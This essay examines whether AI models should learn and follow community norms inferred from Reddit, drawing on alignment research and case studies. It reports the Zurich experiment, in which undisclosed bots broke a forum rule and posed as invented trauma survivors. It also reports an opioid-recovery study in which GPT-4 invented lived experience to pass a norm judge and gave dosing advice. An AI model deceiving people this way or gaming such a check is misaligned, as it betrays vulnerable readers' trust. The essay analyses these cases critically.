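Leibo and colleagues think people disagree about values in ways that explanation would not remove. They therefore reject an assumption often made in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, that people share some deep goal for the system to discover and serve. In their view, societies hold together despite these disagreements because they have ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and a shared sense of what is appropriate. In many places, for example, it is impolite to bring up politics with people who may disagree, which lets them get along without settling their disagreements.

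On this view, an AI system needs to behave acceptably in each place where people use it, which doesn't require knowing the true human values. A comedy-writing assistant may swear but a kindergarten teacher's assistant may not, so a single standard would serve neither well. Leibo and colleagues propose that a company supply a base model with basic ethical and legal safeguards and let communities adapt their own copies. The bot in r/shittyaskscience could then joke while the one in r/askscience didn't, without anyone having to decide which was better aligned.

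They also think that learning from people solves a problem that troubled earlier safety researchers. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it is hard to write a numerical reward that captures every such distinction. A language model has already learned that the phone probably belongs to somebody, so one can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would.

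Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) reach a similar position through a different argument in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the premise that instructions are always incomplete. They imagine a retailer that tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reputation. A local official then urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The instructions don't cover this, but a human employee would have some idea of what the law allows and what other people would condemn.

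An agent in that position needs what they call normative competence, which is the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour prompted them, and adjust. It has to do this as it acts, because norms change and nobody can load all of them into the agent in advance.

Many of these norms are arbitrary. Wynn and colleagues give dress codes and greeting rituals as examples. A model couldn't derive these rules from a general principle such as avoiding harm. They argue that training on people's preferences doesn't teach a model these rules either, because it fits the model to individuals or averages of individuals, while a norm depends on what a group enforces together. They also think arbitrary rules help keep a group's system of norms stable. One possible reason is that people who see others enforce a harmless rule can expect them to enforce an important one.

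This is a good argument that models should be able to recognise local norms, but a weaker one that they should always obey them. Hadfield and colleagues themselves separate competence from compliance. A model needs competence even to break a norm sensibly. For example, a model that doesn't know a group answers bad news with jokes can't weigh that custom against a member's need for sympathy.

Hadfield and colleagues' account of compliance doesn't explain how an agent would know whether blame is deserved. They borrow Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer who judges one's conduct. Smith's moral person avoids deserving blame, even when nobody would actually blame them. But the agent that Hadfield and colleagues describe predicts what a community will classify as wrong and how likely punishment is, then adjusts to the risk. Taken literally, this agent would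 post an anecdote in r/askscience whenever no moderators were active, and would join in an unjust condemnation if staying out of it were risky. The essay sometimes refers to "fair" punishment, but you can't tell from a record of punishments which ones were fair, so the standard has to come from somewhere else.

### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume observed that a conclusion about what anyone ought to do never follows from facts alone, but also needs a premise about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies this to AI systems that learn values from behaviour. Someone who picks one of two answers may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding, or a plan to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri concludes that more behavioural data can't resolve the ambiguity.

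Whether a vote came from conviction or from a wish to fit in is a question of fact. Researchers can't tell from the votes, but they can partly find out by surveying people about approval and expectations separately. Whether a model should act on people's convictions is a moral question that a survey can't answer.

One reply to Hume is to assume a moral principle openly and use the data only to fill in the details. For example, if the principle is that guests in a community should follow its rules as long as the rules harm nobody, a discussion log can show what those rules are. Spizzirri considers a technical version of this reply, in which designers assume that a person's values take the form of a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) and estimate it from behaviour. He argues that this only moves the gap between "is" and "ought", because the assumption is itself a moral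 commitment.

He is right, but relocating the gap is useful because people can read and dispute a stated principle such as "follow harmless house rules". They can't do that if a model is trained on votes with no principle stated. Human newcomers need the same principle to get from "people here dislike anecdotes" to "I shouldn't post one", and Hume's point doesn't make it unreasonable for them to comply.

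Conflicts between values are harder to resolve. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale. A moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy will sacrifice something whatever weights its designers choose. Reddit scores have the same problem because they add upvotes cast for accuracy to upvotes cast for kindness. Readers can tell from the totals which comment won, but not whether it balanced those values correctly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) sensibly treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard, and calls for a procedure that separates legitimate differences from preventable harm.

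Leibo and colleagues accept much of this. They say that "appropriate" does not map neatly onto "morally good", and point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that people ask women more often than men to do dull but necessary tasks at work, and that women more often accept. The result is unfair even if everyone involved thinks they are behaving appropriately.

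Their case for norms therefore rests on a moral premise of its own, that following local norms usually helps people who disagree to live together. The premise is plausible, but a model's reason to follow a norm disappears when the norm doesn't help people live together, or helps some of them at the expense of others.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a 2026 version of the theory, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues go further and treat standards of good reasoning as norms too, which vary between communities. This makes it harder to say what standpoint anyone can criticise a community from. If no standpoint is neutral, the criticism has to come from other communities, and it is then unclear which of them should have a say.

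### Who is entitled to decide

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) contrasts two views of who should set the constraints on AI systems. In a democratic approach, the people affected decide, while in an epistocratic one, everyone defers to experts on moral questions.

A community's norms often affect people outside it, so a vote among its members on Reddit can be less democratic than it looks. Imagine a forum in which landlords upvote tips for turning away families with children. The landlords lack the democratic authority to settle the matter, however strongly they agree, because the families who bear the consequences don't get a vote. The landlords have a much better claim to decide whether their forum allows memes, since that mainly affects them.

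Hadfield and colleagues describe how groups nest inside one another. Under the US constitution, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. A model could follow the same pattern, applying a subreddit's norms within limits set by Reddit's own rules and by law. This deals with the clearest cases, but it does little about a forum whose harmful advice is legal and offers no protection where the law is unjust.

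The company that supplies the model could add its own limits. Leibo and colleagues describe an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They think it is a serious question whether the supplier should prevent this, since a powerful company would be overruling a smaller group, and they expect the right answer to depend on the circumstances and the law. That seems too hesitant for this example, but their general worry is reasonable, because outsiders are often bad at telling harmful speech from unfamiliar speech. Leibo and colleagues report that automated systems give high toxicity scores to drag queens' posts that use insults affectionately, and that both machines and human moderators flag posts in African American English too often.

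A limit is more likely to block the right replies if it specifies a harm and who would suffer it. In an eating-disorder forum, the rule "Don't encourage anyone to stop eating" would block the dangerous replies and allow affectionate insults. A general ban on toxic language could block the insults and allow the dangerous replies, since encouragement to starve can be polite.

Even a harmless norm can override members who dislike it but keep quiet, or who never had a say. One can reply that every rule has losers, and Leibo and colleagues think a society's stability depends on the losers staying engaged and seeing the process as legitimate. People can also move to a forum they like better, as some members of r/wallstreetbets did, but moving is hard when their friends and most of the readers stay behind.

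Enforcement by a model could also be harder on dissenters than enforcement by people. Moderators miss things and members don't always object, so unpopular styles survive in places that get less attention. A bot that checked every comment against the inferred norm would cover those places too. Members who tolerated the norm partly because people enforced it loosely might then stop tolerating it, and their earlier votes wouldn't predict this.

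An average is especially misleading when members are still arguing about a norm. Suppose 55% of the votes on anecdotes in a forum are favourable. If a model reads this as approval and posts anecdotes in every thread, it takes a side in the argument. Hadfield and colleagues argue that as groups grow, they need an identifiable body to resolve such disputes. In a subreddit, this might be the moderators or a poll that members accept as binding. Until one of these settles the dispute, a model can describe the disagreement to a newcomer who asks, and leave anecdotes out of its own replies if that offends nobody.

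### Approval without consent

An experiment on r/changemyview shows what can go wrong when a model fits a community's tastes without its members' permission. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to test whether AI could change people's minds. For one of the three versions of their system, they fine-tuned a model on comments that had earned a "delta", the mark members give to someone who has changed their view, to match the community's style and implicit norms.

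According to Digital Money Box's *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months and received 137 deltas. So by the community's own measure, members approved of quite a few of the comments. But r/changemyview had a written rule against AI-generated comments. In an email to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers admitted breaking the rule and argued that the topic's importance to society justified it.

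In some of the comments, the bots also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The moderators told their members about the experiment in April 2025. In their statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they said that the ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the commission again. The moderators filed a complaint. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, but that the principal investigator received a warning.

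The people who gave the deltas were sincere, but they had a false belief about who was speaking. Someone who gives a delta to an assault survivor is partly trusting the survivor's account. If they learned that the survivor was invented, they might well take the delta back. The deltas therefore don't reflect people's considered views, and a model trained on them would learn to invent more survivors.

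A newcomer can learn a forum's norms by reading it for weeks and then join in without asking anybody's consent, and nobody thinks this is unethical. The other members can question, argue with or ban the newcomer, and they know roughly what kind of being they are dealing with. The bots on r/changemyview were different because members didn't know they were bots and so had no chance to respond to them as bots. Wynn and colleagues warn that better norm learning could make this sort of deceptive conformity easier.

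Consent is also hard to obtain properly. Moderators can permit a bot, but they can't speak for everyone whose old comments trained it. The developers of density-guided training said a community's consent and oversight should come before any deployment, but they didn't settle who would give that consent. A workable minimum might be for moderators to approve the bot, announce it, label its replies and give members a way to have it removed. Leibo and colleagues likewise suggest disclosing when a system is designed to track a particular group's culture.

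### Norms that a model can't honestly follow

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* provides the most direct test of whether norms for human members suit an AI system. The researchers studied five subreddits where people discuss recovery from opioid use: r/OpiatesRecovery, r/Suboxone, r/Methadone, r/Opiates and r/OpiatesWithdrawal. They collected norms for people who reply to requests for support from three sources:

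- Written rules. The subreddits had 42. After discarding those that didn't concern text replies, the researchers grouped the rest into six norms, including ones against directive treatment advice and against stigma.
- Votes. They picked ten posts from each subreddit whose comments varied most in score. Under each post they compared the highest- and lowest-scoring comments that offered relevant support and had appeared at about the same time.
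- Earlier research. A search that began with 894 articles left 61 that described implicit norms in online health communities.

Some of those 61 articles cover other illnesses, so the combined list may include norms that members of r/Methadone don't hold. It is still more careful than a list based on votes alone, and some norms, such as the one against directive advice, appear in both the rules and the votes.

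The researchers then had GPT-4 reply to posts from a collection of 17,341 requests for support. A second model, Llama-3 70B, judged whether each reply followed each norm, and the researchers compared a small sample of its judgements with human labels. Three of the researchers, all with clinical expertise, also read 50 posts with GPT-4's replies and looked for possible harm, including in replies that followed the norms.

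| Norm | Replies that followed it | Problem the experts found in some replies |
|---|---|---|
| Use the community's own terms | 80.42% | Words such as "addicts" and "clean", which can stigmatise |
| Validate the person's feelings | 75.03% | Agreement with stopping medication, with no mention of the risks |
| Avoid directive advice | 65.01% | Vagueness when someone seemed to need urgent clinical help |
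| Offer hope and reassurance | 60.27% | Clichés that could leave a distressed person feeling dismissed |
| Share lived experience | 30.02% | Invented memories of coming off medication |

GPT-4 broke the norm against directive advice in 34.99% of replies, for example by recommending specific doses or schedules for reducing doses. About 40% of replies didn't match what the person needed. One, for example, listed medications for someone who had asked about recovering without any. Only 5.14% of replies cited a source.

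GPT-4 almost always respected people's anonymity (94.37%) and avoided promoting a business (98.76%). The researchers suggest that it had probably seen written rules like these in training. A simpler explanation is that there is seldom any reason to advertise a clinic when replying to a stranger in withdrawal, so a model could follow the norm against promotion without having learned it.

In the last row of the table, the judge counted a reply as following the norm if it described first-hand experience, so GPT-4 passed by lying. In one reply it claimed to have quit "subs" (Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction). In another it combined an invented history with advice about a dose, which a reader might trust more because it seemed to come from experience. Training a model to score higher on this norm would train it to deceive people in recovery.

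Spizzirri describes how a concept can split when technology makes a new distinction possible. "Transparency" once meant giving a clear explanation, but a model can give a clear explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. The norm of sharing lived experience has split in a similar way. When only people replied, members had little need to add that somebody should actually have had the experience.

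The speaker's identity matters for other norms too. Leibo and colleagues model human behaviour as an answer to the question of what a person like oneself does in a situation like this. A model that has learned from members' comments has learned how members answer that question, and members in recovery draw on their own memories to answer it. Two people in recovery may jokingly call each other "high-functioning addicts", but the experts thought that such slang could stigmatise when it came from a machine.

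*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation, which is that norms attach to relationships, such as those between friends or between a teacher and a student. In one of its examples, a chatbot tells a lonely and depressed user that it can't discuss personal matters. That reply would be badly wrong from a mental health screener but perhaps acceptable from a maths tutor. AI systems also differ from people in ways that affect which roles they can fill. They probably have no conscious experience, they don't get tired, and the companies that run them shape each conversation. When a member of r/OpiatesRecovery writes "message me any time", a person has chosen to make that offer, whereas the same words from a chatbot are closer to a description of a service.

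The experts in the opioid study identified risks by reading the replies, and nobody in recovery received them, so the study doesn't show how often a conforming reply would hurt someone. The researchers tested only one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well invent fewer memories and give fewer doses, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But a more capable model still hasn't recovered from an addiction. It can either invent lived experience or leave it out, and leaving it out breaks the norm as members practise it.

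A better approach is to ask what the norm is for. If members share their experience so that others feel less alone and hear what has worked, a model could say that it is an AI and link to posts in which members describe their own experience. GPT-4 pointed people towards others like them in 39.03% of replies, though sometimes too vaguely for a reader to find the group. Members should confirm that this is the norm's purpose, and they may say that they want no AI replies to such posts at all. The researchers suggest that moderators could let people tag a post to discourage AI replies.

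Clinicians and members may also disagree about a norm, which again raises the question of who should decide. Members have a strong claim to decide how they address one another, but a weaker claim to decide whether a model should endorse stopping a medication, because a mistake could kill someone and the advice's popularity is no evidence that it is safe.

### When models write the comments that train them

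All of this assumes that the record shows what people think, which becomes less true as models write more of it. If a researcher trained a new model on r/changemyview's deltas from the months of the Zurich experiment, its examples of good human persuasion could include up to 137 machine-written comments. One version of the Zurich system had learned from earlier deltas, so the new model would partly be learning from an older model's approximation of what the community finds persuasive.

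A simple calculation shows how this can distort a norm. Suppose that 30% of the comments people write in a forum are formal. A share *a* of all comments now comes from a model that copies the current level of formality but adds 10 percentage points, because its developers trained it to sound professional. Researchers retrain it regularly on the latest comments. If R is the share of formal comments in one round, the share in the next is:

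next R = (1 − a) × 0.30 + a × (R + 0.10)

The share stops changing when next R equals R, which gives:

R = 0.30 + 0.10 × a / (1 − a)

| Share of comments the model writes (a) | Formal comments in the forum, eventually |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |

In this example nobody's preferences have changed, and people still write formally 30% of the time. Yet a researcher who took the record at face value would conclude that the forum had become more formal, and much more so in the last row. The drift comes from repeatedly feeding the model's small bias back into the record. A model that copied the record without bias would leave the share at 30%. If people also began to copy the model, the drift would be larger.

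Votes offer only partial protection. A person who upvotes a machine-written comment is expressing a preference only among the comments available. If most of those are formal, a formal comment will usually get the most votes, even in a forum that would have preferred a casual one. If developers trained the model to predict votes, a high score may mostly show that the model is good at getting votes.

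People's expectations can shift as well. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which biases grew as people and AI systems influenced each other, and note that chatbots already sanction users in small ways, by refusing a request or objecting to how someone phrased it. A user who meets the same gentle rebuke every day may come to expect it from people. The norm would then have changed, and a researcher who reported it would be describing the community correctly. But it would be circular to cite the new norm as independent evidence that the chatbot had been right.

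People can also exploit the loop. In 2016, users coordinated to teach Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, to say offensive things. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could keep learning but hold back each new norm until it passes safety tests. That would help against a sudden attack, but probably not against slow drift, in which each step looks harmless.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers only parts of this process. The Zurich experiment shows that undisclosed AI comments can win a community's marks of approval. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* describes a substantial influx of AI-written content into Reddit's health communities and uses posts from January 2018 to September 2021 to avoid it. Neither study tracks a community over several rounds of model training to see whether its norms change.

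Using old data is a reasonable precaution, but the data becomes more outdated each year. Researchers can't learn from a log that ends in 2021 what members expect in late 2026, including what they expect of AI. If people honestly labelled machine-written comments, researchers could exclude them from newer logs. Regular surveys would also help, because members can say what they would prefer to see even when nobody posts it any more.

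### How much each use demands

Not every use of an inferred norm requires all four premises to hold. Which ones must hold depends on how someone uses the norm and who is left to correct it.

| Use | Premises it needs | What happens if the norm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a community | The measure is right | Readers get a false picture, which others can check |
| Advising moderators | The measure is right, and preferably the approval is considered | Moderators may enforce a norm that members don't hold |
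| Adjusting a model's tone | All four, though authority is seldom in doubt | Replies sound odd or offend someone, and developers can usually fix them |
| Settling a moral question | All four, with authority the hardest to establish | Someone may act on bad advice, and people outside the community may suffer |

A description needs the least justification because it doesn't recommend anything. "Formal comments score higher in this forum" can be true whether or not the members are wise, and it is as useful to someone who wants to change the forum as to someone who wants to fit in. The description should still specify that the evidence is votes and whether some of the comments could be machine-written.

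Advice to moderators can rest on somewhat weak evidence, because a person with recognised authority makes the decision. The model must avoid misleading them, but it doesn't have to establish that the community is entitled to ban anecdotes. The main danger is that moderators will treat a pattern in the votes as a mandate, so the advice should include signs of disagreement as well as the average.

Inferred norms seem well suited to guiding a model's tone. Communities have an obvious claim to decide how people talk in them, a slightly stiff reply does little damage, and many tone norms can't be put into words for a prompt. But the opioid study shows that tone isn't always just a matter of style. Using slang can imply that the speaker belongs to the group, and a warm reply can end up agreeing with a dangerous plan. It is therefore reasonable for a model to pick up brevity or plainness from a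 forum's past posts, but for its developers to check with members before it adopts insults, in-group terms or expressions of shared experience.

Models need to take the most care with inferred norms when the question is moral. Suppose someone asks a model whether they should cut off contact with a parent, and thousands of votes in r/AmItheAsshole favour doing so in similar cases. The votes are useful because they may reflect experience the person lacks. But the voters heard one side of each story and bear none of the consequences, and the parent had no say. The model could report how people in the forum tend to judge such cases and why, then help the person think about their own situation, but it shouldn't present the majority's verdict as the answer.
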